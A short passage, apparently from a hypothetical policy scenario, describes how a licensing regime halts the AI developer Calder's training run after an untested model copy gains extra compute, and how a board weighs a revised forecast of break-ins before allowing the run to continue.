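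The three extra days of training gave Calder's newest copy about 10% more compute than the one the testers examined, so nobody knows what it can do. The licence therefore requires Calder to lock away both copies and forbids its staff to use either one. Calder can appeal, but the halt stays in force during the appeal, as an HFEA suspension does.

Calder then has ten working days to explain the result and submit a new forecast. The new figure is 80 break-ins by the end of the run. Stronger security is fairly easy to specify and inspect, and the company can reduce its losses by using the chips for other work. The board still has to decide whether to let Calder finish the run. It can compare the new forecast with the next test result, but it has no accepted standard for how many break-ins are too many.
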